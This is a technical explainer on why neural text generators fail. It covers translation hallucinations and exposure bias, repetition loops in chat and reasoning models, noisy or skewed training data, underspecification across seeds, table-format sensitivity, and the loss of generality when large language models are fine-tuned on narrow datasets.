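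The most important assumption is about recovery. Suppose a text that has gone off track has a 10% chance of returning at each token, while the risk of leaving stays at 1%. The share of tokens that are on track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text gets. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models do recover when they continue from distorted text. Quality fell somewhat, but the loss was limited and did not grow with the length of the preceding text. The paper concluded that researchers may have overestimated exposure bias.

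This seems to contradict what Voita and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different things. A language model that continues a passage only has to return to sensible English, while a translation model also has to return to the content of its source. "Do not drive or use machines" fully meets the first standard and completely fails the second, so evidence that models recover their fluency doesn't show that their output will be faithful to the source.

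Recovering the content is harder because the usual generation loop never revises a token. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampling method that revisits recent tokens and can replace them. Large models can also correct themselves later in the text, though not dependably. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but not the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3%. The models evidently have the ability to find the error, but something about continuing their own text keeps them from using it.

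### Training a model on its own output

Wang and Sennrich tested whether exposure bias causes hallucinations by using a training method that avoids it. They first trained their medical translator by maximum likelihood, then trained it further by minimum risk training. In this method the network writes several translations of each training sentence, and a formula scores how far each one is from the human translation. The training then lowers the average penalty, weighted by how probable the network considers each translation:

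$$\text{risk}=\sum_{\tilde y}P(\tilde y\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

Here *x* is the source sentence, *y* the human translation, *ỹ* a translation by the network, and Δ the penalty, which is 1 minus a version of BLEU for single sentences. If the network produces a bad translation (penalty 0.9) with probability 0.7 and a good one (penalty 0.2) with probability 0.3, the risk is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the risk falls to 0.41. This training uses the network's own translations, so the network learns from the kind of text it has to continue when it is used. Wang and Sennrich sampled four translations per sentence.

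Two bilingual people then judged 500 translations from each system in the four unfamiliar domains. The experiment included versions with and without label smoothing, a common technique that discourages the network from putting all the probability on one token.

| Training | Hallucinations, other domains | Hallucinations, medical | BLEU, other domains | BLEU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 35% | 2% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
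| The same, then minimum risk | 29% | not judged | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 33% | 1% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| The same, then minimum risk | 26% | not judged | 12.0 | 58.8 |

Minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations, and both reductions are statistically significant. It did not improve the BLEU score on medical text, so a developer who tested only on this familiar data would have seen no reason to use it. The output for "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") improved from "Do not pass it" to "We have found it". The translation of the Koran verse became "Do not apply to dleugner", which is still wrong, but a reader can tell that it is.

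Wang and Sennrich also looked at why a wrong start persists. For unfamiliar sentences, they compared the probability the network assigned to each token of the correct translation with the probabilities it assigned to "distractors", random sentences of the same length from the medical data. The correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few tokens. After that, the network trained by maximum likelihood assigned about the same probability to a random medical sentence as to the right answer, so the later probabilities would not penalize a hallucination that had already begun. For medical sources, the correct translation had a much larger lead at the start, which helps explain why hallucinations were rare there. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the right and the random sentence at later tokens.

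The drop in hallucinations shows that the training method matters, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because minimum risk training changes more than the text the network continues from. It also judges whole sentences instead of single tokens and directly rewards overlap with the human translation, and either change could have helped. Voita and colleagues provide some independent support for the role of the preceding text, though they measured the source's influence, not hallucinations. During training, they replaced 10% of the tokens in the preceding translation with random ones. This exposes the network to faulty text without changing what it is trained to maximise, and it too raised the source's influence. When they put the random tokens in the source sentence instead and then tested the network with an unrelated start, the source's influence fell.

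The hallucinations that remained suggest that exposure bias isn't the whole cause. If it were, a method that avoids it should have brought the rate close to the 1% or 2% seen on medical text, but the rate stayed at 26% or more. However, the network had practised on its own mistakes with medical sentences only, so it may still have been unprepared for the mistakes it makes with film subtitles. Wang and Sennrich claim only that exposure bias is partially to blame, and the numbers support that. Faults in the training data, such as human translations that don't match their sources, may be another cause.

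### Repetition

A generator's output can also stop matching its input when the generator repeats itself. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a network trained on Wikipedia articles continue a passage about a lunar crater. With greedy decoding, it wrote that the South Crater "is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", then repeated that sentence again and again. People almost never do this. Only 0.02% of the sentences in that Wikipedia collection repeat the one before.

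The cause is a feedback loop that Holtzman and colleagues had observed in GPT-2. Each time a phrase occurs, it becomes more likely to occur again. This was true of the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random strings of words. Xu and colleagues measured the effect by feeding their network a sentence repeated up to 100 times and recording the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off.

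Sentences that were initially more probable gained the most probability and reached the highest levels. This explains why greedy decoding, which tends to produce probable sentences, is so prone to loops. Sampling produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less, and it can also leave a loop by chance. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) confirmed that self-reinforcement is strong in text a model generates with greedy decoding and weaker with sampling.

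Larger models have the same tendency. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in the prompt raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions had a large effect in every large language model tested, whatever its size. The effect also occurs in speech models that listen and speak at the same time. In an experiment reported in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), the more often the experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, the more often the models went on to say it.

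Repetitive loops may come from too much copying, an ability that is normally useful. A Transformer's attention is split among many parallel units called heads, and some of these, known as induction heads, complete patterns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. When "Michael" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Michael" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Jordan". Without this, a model could hardly keep names straight. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), work from 2025 suggests that loops arise when induction heads dominate the prediction and leave the other heads with little influence. The survey also describes particular neurons later in the network that amplify the copying signal.

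### Loops in reasoning models

Better training data and larger models made loops less common in ordinary chat models, but loops have returned in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to several open models and counted a response as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%.

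Both had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model. In a similar pair of student and teacher models, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the extra looping must come from what the student failed to learn. The student also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

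To see how imperfect learning could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a maze. The correct route leads from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. At every point in the training examples, the walker takes the correct step with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. The correct branch is hard to identify, so a network that can't tell the five apart divides the 0.7 equally and gives each branch 0.14. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, which makes it the most probable step. Under greedy decoding, the network therefore goes back to the start every time, although the training examples mostly go forward.

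The trained network behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5% of mazes, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. On mazes with shorter branches, where the right choice is easier to learn, it reached the goal almost every time and hardly looped. The maze is far simpler than real reasoning, as Pipis and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation fits their finding that hard problems cause more loops. They also found that the self-reinforcement described above mostly makes a loop harder to leave once something else has started it.

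In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models on 700 problems chosen to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of the problems. Closed models looped less often. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5% with their reasoning mode on. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the same closed models never looped on a set of ordinary competition problems.

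Loops of repeated digits were common in every type of model, but loops of repeated statements occurred almost only in reasoning models, at rates of up to 45%, compared with less than 3% for ordinary chat models. Duan and colleagues saw no clear relation between model size and looping, which seems to conflict with Pipis and colleagues' findings. In Duan and colleagues' figures, the rate falls from 62% to 50% as models grow in one family but stays near 30% in another. Size probably helps only where it reduces errors in learning.

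Duan and colleagues looked inside two of the open models and found that loops start abruptly. The probability of the top token jumps to nearly 1, and the network's internal state becomes almost identical from one repetition to the next. Before repeating itself word for word, the model rephrases the same idea several times, often beginning with "But" or "Wait". The word "Wait" also helps models notice their errors, so more reflection is not always better. A simple detector based on the internal state predicted 64% to 76% of these loops, typically more than 40 sentences ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

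Duan and colleagues think loops persist because the models they examined attend mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, the next output depends mostly on those repetitions, and the original problem has almost no influence.

### How the two failures compare

When a model produces unrelated text or a repetition loop, the text it has already written influences the output more than the input does. In a hallucination, that text cues phrases the network learned in training, such as the warning about driving, while in a loop the network copies the text itself. The maze calculation may apply to both. If a translation model can't identify the right word among many specific candidates, it will spread its probability thinly among them, and a stock phrase can then become the most likely output. However, Pipis and colleagues did not test this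 on translation.

| | Unrelated text | Repetition loop |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong words | Common phrases in the training data | The output itself |
| Appearance | Fluent and plausible | Obviously faulty |
| How to detect it | Compare the output with the input | Count repeated phrases |
| Effect of a wider beam | More frequent | Less frequent than with greedy decoding |
| Effect of more random sampling | Likely to add errors | Much less frequent |

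Wider beam search produced more hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's experiment with label smoothing. In unfamiliar domains, 27% of translations were hallucinations with greedy decoding, 33% when beam search kept four candidates, and 39% when it kept 50. A hallucination is less probable than a correct translation for the first few tokens but about as probable after that, so a wider beam is more likely to keep it past those tokens. Minimum risk training lowered the rates to 24%, 26% and 32%, but they still rose with beam size.

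How often a model loops depends heavily on the decoding method. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 web texts, 74% of the continuations ended in a loop with greedy decoding and 29% with a beam of 16, a drop partly due to wider beams producing shorter texts. Nucleus sampling brought the rate down to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% in human writing. Decoding also matters a great deal for reasoning models. The 32-billion-parameter model that looped in 37% of its responses under greedy decoding looped on only two of 30 competition problems when Duan and colleagues tested it with a less rigid decoding setting, although they also defined a loop differently.

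The unrestricted sampling that produced the "Bolivian Cavalleros" almost eliminated loops in GPT-2, but Holtzman and colleagues suggest that each improbable token makes it harder for the model to recover, which is the same accumulation of errors that exposure bias predicts. Random sampling also doesn't correct the model's faulty probabilities. In a version of the maze whose training examples included some wrong turns, the network took 67 steps on average when sampling at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would have taken 25.

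For someone adapting a generator to a new dataset, repetitive loops are less of a concern than fluent sentences about the wrong subject. A few lines of code can detect a repeated phrase and rerun the generator with different settings. No check that simple can detect a sentence about the wrong subject, because the program would have to compare the sentence's meaning with the input.

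## Why does training on one dataset tie a generator to that dataset?

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a generator to make the reference texts in a dataset as probable as possible, so the generator learns anything in the data that helps predict them. It learns the task, which is all a user with new data wants from it, but also the particular names, the writers' mistakes and coincidences in how the examples were collected.

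### Names and relations missing from the training data

In *Neural data-to-text generation*, the networks for each step of the WebNLG pipelines were as brittle as the end-to-end generators. The table compares the GRU networks for the first three steps, and the separate naming network for the last, with the best simple method for each step.

| Step | Network, seen subjects | Network, unseen subjects | Best simple method, unseen subjects |
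|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the facts | 56% | 10% | 44% |
| Dividing them into sentences | 63% | 13% | 30% |
| Choosing a template (BLEU) | 49.3 | 23.6 | 39.4 |
| Naming things | 70% | 7% | 50% |

A trained network can order facts worse than chance because it writes out a list of relation names instead of rearranging the facts it receives, and it was never trained to output relations that didn't occur in the training data. A random order still contains the right relations. In a manual check of 75 examples covering seen and unseen subjects, the two ordering networks kept all the relations in only about three quarters of cases, while the simple methods always kept them.

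The naming network has a similar limitation. It represents each person or place by a vector learned during training, so it has no learned vector for one that never appeared in the training data.

Methods without a neural network can have this weakness too. A lookup table that returned the most common way to divide a set of facts into sentences fell from 45% on seen subjects to 6% on unseen ones. Methods fail this way when they need information that the dataset doesn't contain. Pretraining supplies much of that information, which is probably why the largest mT5 lost only a quarter of its score on new WebNLG data.

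### Learning the writers' mistakes

The crowdworkers who described restaurants for the E2E dataset earned two US cents for about 20 seconds' work, according to Dušek, Novikova and Rieser's *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019). They wrote a fifth of the texts from pictures instead of lists of facts, and in those they tended to leave out whatever is hard to draw, such as the fact that a venue is a restaurant. The organisers collected several descriptions of each input, hoping this would help generators cope with the noise in the data.

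In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) compared generators trained on the original data with generators trained on a cleaned version. They kept the texts and corrected the inputs to match. For example, one input listed seven facts about a venue called Cotto, including a price below £20 and a riverside location. A crowdworker wrote "Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre", then mentioned the nearby pub and the low rating. The corrected input omits the price and changes the location to the city centre.

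They measured the damage by the slot error rate:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{added}+\text{missing}+\text{wrong facts}}{\text{facts in the input}}$$

One of the seven facts is missing from the Cotto text and another is wrong, so the text's error rate is 29%. A program that searched the texts for typical phrases estimated the rate at 17.7% for the whole training set. The program made at least one mistake in 39 of the 200 examples that the researchers checked by hand.

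Their main generator, TGen, came in a plain version and in one with a reranker, which produces several candidate texts and picks the one that best matches the input according to a separate classifier. On the original test set, the error rates were:

| Training data | Plain generator | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Corrected for added facts only | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| Corrected for missing facts only | 2.6% | 0.5% |
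| Fully corrected | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Cleaning the training data cut errors by 94% in the plain generator and by 97% in the version with the reranker. Before cleaning, the plain generator's error rate was close to that of its training data, and nearly all its errors were omissions. A hand check of 100 texts from the version with the reranker found 22 missing facts after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data.

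The medical translation models invented content instead of omitting it. Dušek and colleagues note that work on translation, image captions and sports reports mostly describes invented content. Models evidently learn different errors from different datasets, as the unsupported claims of the XSum summarisers also suggest.

Cleaning doesn't work for every design. The error rate of SC-LSTM, an older generator in the same study, fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%. Cleaning also made the inputs more varied. Texts that had shared one input now often had different ones, so the number of distinct inputs in the training set rose from 4,862 to 8,362. Dušek and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate data, because it also appeared on a cleaned test set with equally varied inputs. But a generator trained on more varied inputs would also do better on that test set, so some of the gain may come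 from variety.

All these tests were about restaurants. They show that a generator copies its dataset's faults, but they don't measure how much those faults affect its output on other subjects. Still, someone who adapts such a generator starts with a model that has learned to leave out some facts.

### Skewed data and shortcuts

Even an accurate dataset covers some things much better than others. In *Evaluation rules!*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and colleagues (2020) counted how often each relation occurs in WebNLG's training set. The most common, "country", occurs 2,150 times, but 76 of the 246 relations occur fewer than ten times. The number of examples per phrasing also varies. Among inputs with a single fact, "location" has 177 examples that use 22 different phrasings, while "fullName" has three examples, each phrased differently.

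They predict that end-to-end generators will do worse on the rare relations. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They argue that WebNLG alone can't provide a proper test, since rare relations may also differ from common ones in other ways. They propose using rules to generate several versions of a dataset that differ only in how skewed they are, then training the same generator on each.

If a dataset is extremely skewed, a generator can do well on it without learning the task. For example, suppose the places in a set of weather reports differ but the weather is always the same. A generator trained on these reports would learn one fixed forecast with a gap for the place name. It would do well on test examples from the same collection, but its output would be false as soon as the weather changed.

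Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the right answer in the dataset but not in general. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer in the training images, but they would be missing when a doctor used the network to make a first diagnosis. More images of the same kind would not help, because a network that ignored the ink would score worse on them.

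The medical translator's habit of following "Do not" with a warning about driving is arguably a shortcut of the same kind.

### Same training, different generators

Sometimes several patterns fit the training data equally well. Suppose every input in a restaurant dataset lists the name first. A generator that copies the first field and one that copies the field labelled "name" will score the same until a user reorders the fields.

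D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Let *R*_P(*f*) be the average error of a model *f* on data from the same source *P* as the training data. Training can then return any model in the set

$$\mathcal{F}^*=\{f : R_P(f)\approx \min_g R_P(g)\}$$

and two models in this set can have very different errors on data from another source. If a shortcut is the best way to predict the training data, every training run should learn it. If several patterns are equally good, different runs may learn different ones. Researchers can therefore detect underspecification by repeating the training with a new random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the order of the examples.

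Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained a small symbol-rewriting generator 50 times. Each of the 40 input symbols has its own set of output symbols, and the generator must replace each input symbol with three symbols from that symbol's set. The training inputs were 5 to 10 symbols long, and none contained the same symbol twice. A generator that had learned the rule would also handle repeated symbols and other lengths.

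| Test inputs | Mean accuracy | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training inputs | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| With repeated symbols | 86.7% | 45.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 4 symbols long | 64.4% | 32.8% | 96.4% |
| 11 to 15 symbols long | 32.1% | 0.2% | 97.6% |

The 50 generators' results were indistinguishable on inputs like the training inputs, but on longer inputs one generator was almost always right and another almost always wrong. No seed solved all three unusual test sets. The run that did best on long inputs did worst on repeated symbols, and no run averaged more than 79.5% across the three sets.

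The task is artificial and the network is tiny. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) notes that the early studies of this kind all used simple synthetic tasks whose training sets deliberately left out certain examples. The paper instead studied BERT, a pretrained model that reads text but isn't designed to write it, and found that copies with similar test scores generalised very differently.

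D'Amour and colleagues found the same with real sentences. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models' scores correlated about equally well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender differences in similarity and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All 100 models had the same training data, so the data alone can't explain why some relied on gender so much more than others.

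There is much less evidence about large generators. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that few studies compare several seeds because fine-tuning a large model is expensive. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds for language models fine-tuned on standard classification tasks. The variance in accuracy was 18.2 on one task (a standard deviation of about 4 points) and 0.07 on another. So the seed can matter even on familiar data, but the study didn't test the models on unfamiliar data or have them write texts. We can't know how much of Reiter's trouble came from underspecification, but he downloaded finished models, and a finished model usually comes from one of many possible runs that could have produced the same published score.

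### Why one test set hides all this

Researchers often rank generators on a leaderboard, a public table of scores on a shared test set. If the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples, these weaknesses can go unnoticed.

Names missing from the training data do no harm when the test set contains only familiar ones, as the Czech restaurant data showed. The skew towards common relations is hard to see in an average score. Even if each of the 76 rarest WebNLG relations occurred nine times, they would total 684 occurrences, less than a third of the number for "country" alone. If a generator failed on all of them, its average score would drop very little on a test set with the same proportions.

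Noise is worse, because the test references contain it too. With the reranker, training on cleaned data cut TGen's errors by 97%, yet its BLEU score on the original test set fell from 66.4 to 66.2 and its ROUGE-L from 69.2 to 67.9. The far more accurate generator would have ranked slightly lower on a leaderboard. The scores probably fell because the references omit facts too, so a complete text matches them less closely. Dušek and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a small loss of fluency, but when they checked texts by hand, they found slight disfluencies in only 5 of 100 after cleaning, compared with 14 before.

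An in-domain test can't detect underspecification, because the competing models by definition do equally well on it. The way developers choose a model may add to the problem. *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models* (2023) trained networks to transform strings and found that training scores were a much weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. It suggests that this may be because developers keep the version that does best on validation data from the same source. The nearly equal validation scores of the four mT5 models were also a poor guide to their performance on new data.

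### Do pretrained models have the same problem?

Large pretrained models are trained on text about so many people and places that few names are completely new to them. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) tested whether rare names still cause trouble. They asked instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to describe triples about well-known subjects, such as London, and obscure ones, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. In English, the larger model of each family scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower for obscure subjects on BERTScore, which compares meanings. These models reached about 0.65 on that metric. BLEU scores differed by at most one point.

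That is far smaller than the collapse of the end-to-end WebNLG generators. The comparison isn't quite fair, because obscure subjects in TailNLG still have familiar relations such as "place of birth". Some scores were even better for the obscure subjects, perhaps because models add claims about famous people that aren't in the input. Given only who Karl Marx's wife was and that he was stateless, one model wrote in Italian that he was apathetic about citizenship and preferred to be stateless.

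Draetta and colleagues rely more on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. Perplexity was higher for obscure subjects with Llama and Qwen, but lower with Gemma. It is weak evidence about quality in any case, since a rare name is improbable even in a good sentence.

A pretrained model can also make errors by changing its input to fit what it learned about the world. *OMNIA* (2026) asked a language model to turn 500 machine-generated triples, some of them false, into sentences. With a simple request, the model changed the meaning of 38. When the prompt told it to express each triple as given, whether valid or not, it got all 500 right. A fine-tuned generator would tend to fall back on its dataset instead. The pretrained model's fault could affect users whose data are correct but surprising, such as a record temperature. Unlike a gap in a fine-tuned generator's data, this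 fault went away with a better prompt.

The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) notes that pretrained models are also sensitive to how structured data are written as text. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) gave models the same networks of facts in several formats. The average score was 0.42 with structured JSON, a common data format, and 0.34 with JSON-LD, a more complex format based on it. A plain list of facts also did well, possibly because such lists are common in instruction-tuning data. If so, the sensitivity to format is a mild form of the coverage problem. But the weaker formats also contain long web identifiers and take many more tokens, which could explain the difference without any gap in training.

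Results conflict on how much a table's format affects search systems, which find tables instead of writing about them. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) calls retrieval broadly stable across six formats, although one system ranked the right table first for 19% to 26% of questions, depending on the format. In *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026), one system's share ranged from 8% to 34% on the same tables.

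The largest effect comes from an experiment that changed only the layout. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, asked three small instruction-tuned models to look up a value in tables of 256 cells. They wrote each table either row by row, with the column names listed once at the top, or column by column, with each name beside its values. Accuracy with the row-by-row layout was 42 to 54 points higher than with the column-by-column layout for tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, but 35 to 59 points lower for tables with 4 rows and 64 columns.

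The wrong answers explain the reversal. When one of the models read a wide table row by row, it picked a value from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. It could find the right record but not count along it to the right field. The layout is enough to explain this without narrow training, because it separates a value from its label. The models have only about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the tables contain random values, so larger models may cope better with real data. But a developer who turns a wide weather table into text can avoid the risk by keeping each label next to its figures.

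## What does a large language model lose when it is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset?

Pretraining gives a large language model broad coverage of names, subjects and formats. Fine-tuning it on one dataset usually improves its output on similar data, but the model may lose some of that breadth. Researchers can measure the loss by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original.

### Better on familiar data, worse elsewhere

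In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned it on one task at a time, using 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples. Two are writing tasks: summarising the news articles in XSum, and writing the question that goes with a given passage and answer. In the other three, the model picks a label to indicate whether a product review is positive, whether two texts mean the same thing, or whether one text follows from another.

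The fine-tuned models generally beat the original model on data like their training data, even when the original had worked examples in its prompt. The exception was sentiment, which the original already judged very well.

When tested on other datasets for the same task, the models fine-tuned to write summaries or questions did worse than the original model with examples in its prompt. Giving the fine-tuned models examples too did not close the gap, and on three of the four datasets more training data didn't help either. A summariser trained on XSum did worse than the original on CNN/DailyMail, although both datasets consist of news. The models fine-tuned to pick labels transferred much better, beating the original at recognising paraphrases and inferences and roughly matching it on sentiment.

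Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of outputs a task allows. Film reviews and kettle reviews get the same two labels, so a model that has learned to choose between them in one domain can do the same in another. A summary, however, can be almost any sequence of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁶⁰ possible texts of 60 tokens. Good summaries for one dataset may differ greatly from good summaries for another.

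This is plausible, but the experiment's scoring favours the same result. For the label tasks, Yang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels and counted the highest as the model's answer. A model that would have written something else could still be marked correct. The summary tasks had no such restriction on the output, so some of the apparent robustness of classification may come from the scoring rule.

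ROUGE-L, the score for written text, also drops when the style changes. The examples in the original model's prompt presumably showed it the length and style of the new summaries, while a model trained on XSum had learned to write one sentence in the BBC's style. Both models were also limited to 60 tokens per output, which is too short for most of the three- or four-sentence summaries in CNN/DailyMail, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they write complete summaries of that length.

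Style can't explain the whole result, though, because the fine-tuned models saw the same kind of examples and still scored lower. Either the content of their summaries was worse or they had become less able to pick up a style from examples. Losing that ability would matter to anyone adapting a model to a new dataset, since adding a few examples to the prompt is the obvious thing to try.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is another source of doubt. Yang and colleagues used 0.002, and Llama might have lost less at a lower rate. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports broad losses in a larger model at just 0.0001, but after 16 passes through the data, compared with only two for Yang and colleagues. Since the Llama experiment included only one model, the safest conclusion is that a few thousand examples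 can do this kind of damage, though they may not always do so.

Yang and colleagues also reduced the damage by putting one or two worked examples in front of every training input, so that the model was trained to use examples while it learned the task. Scores on familiar data stayed the same or rose slightly, and scores on other datasets improved. On PeerRead, a dataset of scientific peer reviews, the summarisation model trained with one example scored higher than the original model. On science questions, the question-generation model did better than after ordinary fine-tuning but still worse than the original.

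The method did not carry over to the label tasks, where it lowered scores on familiar data. Every label appears in the examples, so the model may have learned to copy one instead of using the input.

### Features that no longer fit together

One explanation for such losses is that fine-tuning changes a network's internal features for familiar inputs more than for unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that this happens in a very simple network. It has a pretrained layer *B*, which turns an input *x* into a few useful features, and a new output layer *v*, called the head, which combines the features into an answer:

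$$f(x)=v^{\top}Bx$$

If *y* is the right answer for a training input and the error is (*f*(*x*) − *y*)², each training step changes *B* in proportion to

$$\nabla_B=2\,(f(x)-y)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

Because the formula ends in *x*, multiplying it by any direction *u* at right angles to all the training inputs gives zero, so training never changes the features *Bu*. Meanwhile, the head adjusts to the altered features of the training inputs. When an input in direction *u* arrives, the network applies the new head to old features, which it no longer fits.

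Suppose an input has two numbers, the right answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and pretraining has already found the feature *x*₁ + *x*₂, which the head only needs to multiply by 2. In the training data, however, *x*₂ is always 0. If the developer freezes the feature and trains only the head, the head's weight reaches 2 and the network is right for every input. If the developer trains both together in very small steps, starting with a head weight of 0, the head's weight stops at about 1.25 and the feature's weight on *x*₁ grows from 1 to about 1.60. The product of these two weights is 2, so every training answer is correct. But the feature's weight on *x*₂ is still 1, so the network multiplies *x*₂ by about 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping the training early would not help, because the head's weight is closest to 2 at the end.

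Kumar and colleagues then tested the prediction on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training data. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings.

| What the developer trains | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The head first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

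Training the whole network gave better results on familiar images than training only the head, but worse results on unfamiliar ones. It did better on only two of the ten unfamiliar sets, both of which closely replicate their training data. Training the head first removes most of the problem because the features no longer have to change to compensate for a bad head.

Much of this may not apply to text generators. In the theory, features for inputs unrelated to the training data don't change at all, but in one of the image classifiers they changed by 0.0167 on average, nearly as much as the 0.0188 for familiar images. The cause in the theory is also a head that starts from random values, which a fine-tuned text generator normally doesn't have. It keeps its output layer from pretraining, as Yang and colleagues' model did even for the label tasks. Features may still change unevenly in a language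 model, but this theory alone doesn't give us reason to expect the near-total failures that researchers have found.

### Answering everything in the training format

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) offer a simpler explanation for those failures, which they call format specialisation, in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter mT5 on RTE, a task in which the model answers "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they kept asking it trivia questions, each with a worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate from English to German.

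Format here means whatever the training outputs have in common, such as their language, length or punctuation. Every RTE answer is one of two words, so every training example pushes the model towards those words, whichever of them is correct. To see when the model learns this, Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels, so that a model could learn the format from the shuffled data but not which sentences follow from which. They then compared the directions in which training on the original and shuffled data would move the weights. At the start of training, the two directions were almost identical (a cosine similarity near 1), so the model was learning little except the format. After 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

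This order of learning suggested a two-stage remedy. First, the developer freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input where a written instruction would go. The soft prompt has too few parameters to learn the whole task, but it can learn the format. Then the developer freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it attached, so the model has less need to learn the format itself. For any other task, the user removes the soft prompt.

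| Test | Original mT5 | Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE | Two-stage fine-tuning on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Trivia questions (exact matches, %) | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
| XSum summaries (ROUGE-2) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

One XSum article reports that Lewis Hamilton won the Italian Grand Prix. The original model summarised it as "Hamilton won the British Grand Prix." After ordinary fine-tuning, the model produced "True", and after two-stage fine-tuning, it produced "Lewis Hamilton won the Italian Grand Prix." Wang and colleagues think that training the model to judge what follows from a text may have made its summaries more faithful, though the gain in ROUGE-2 is small.

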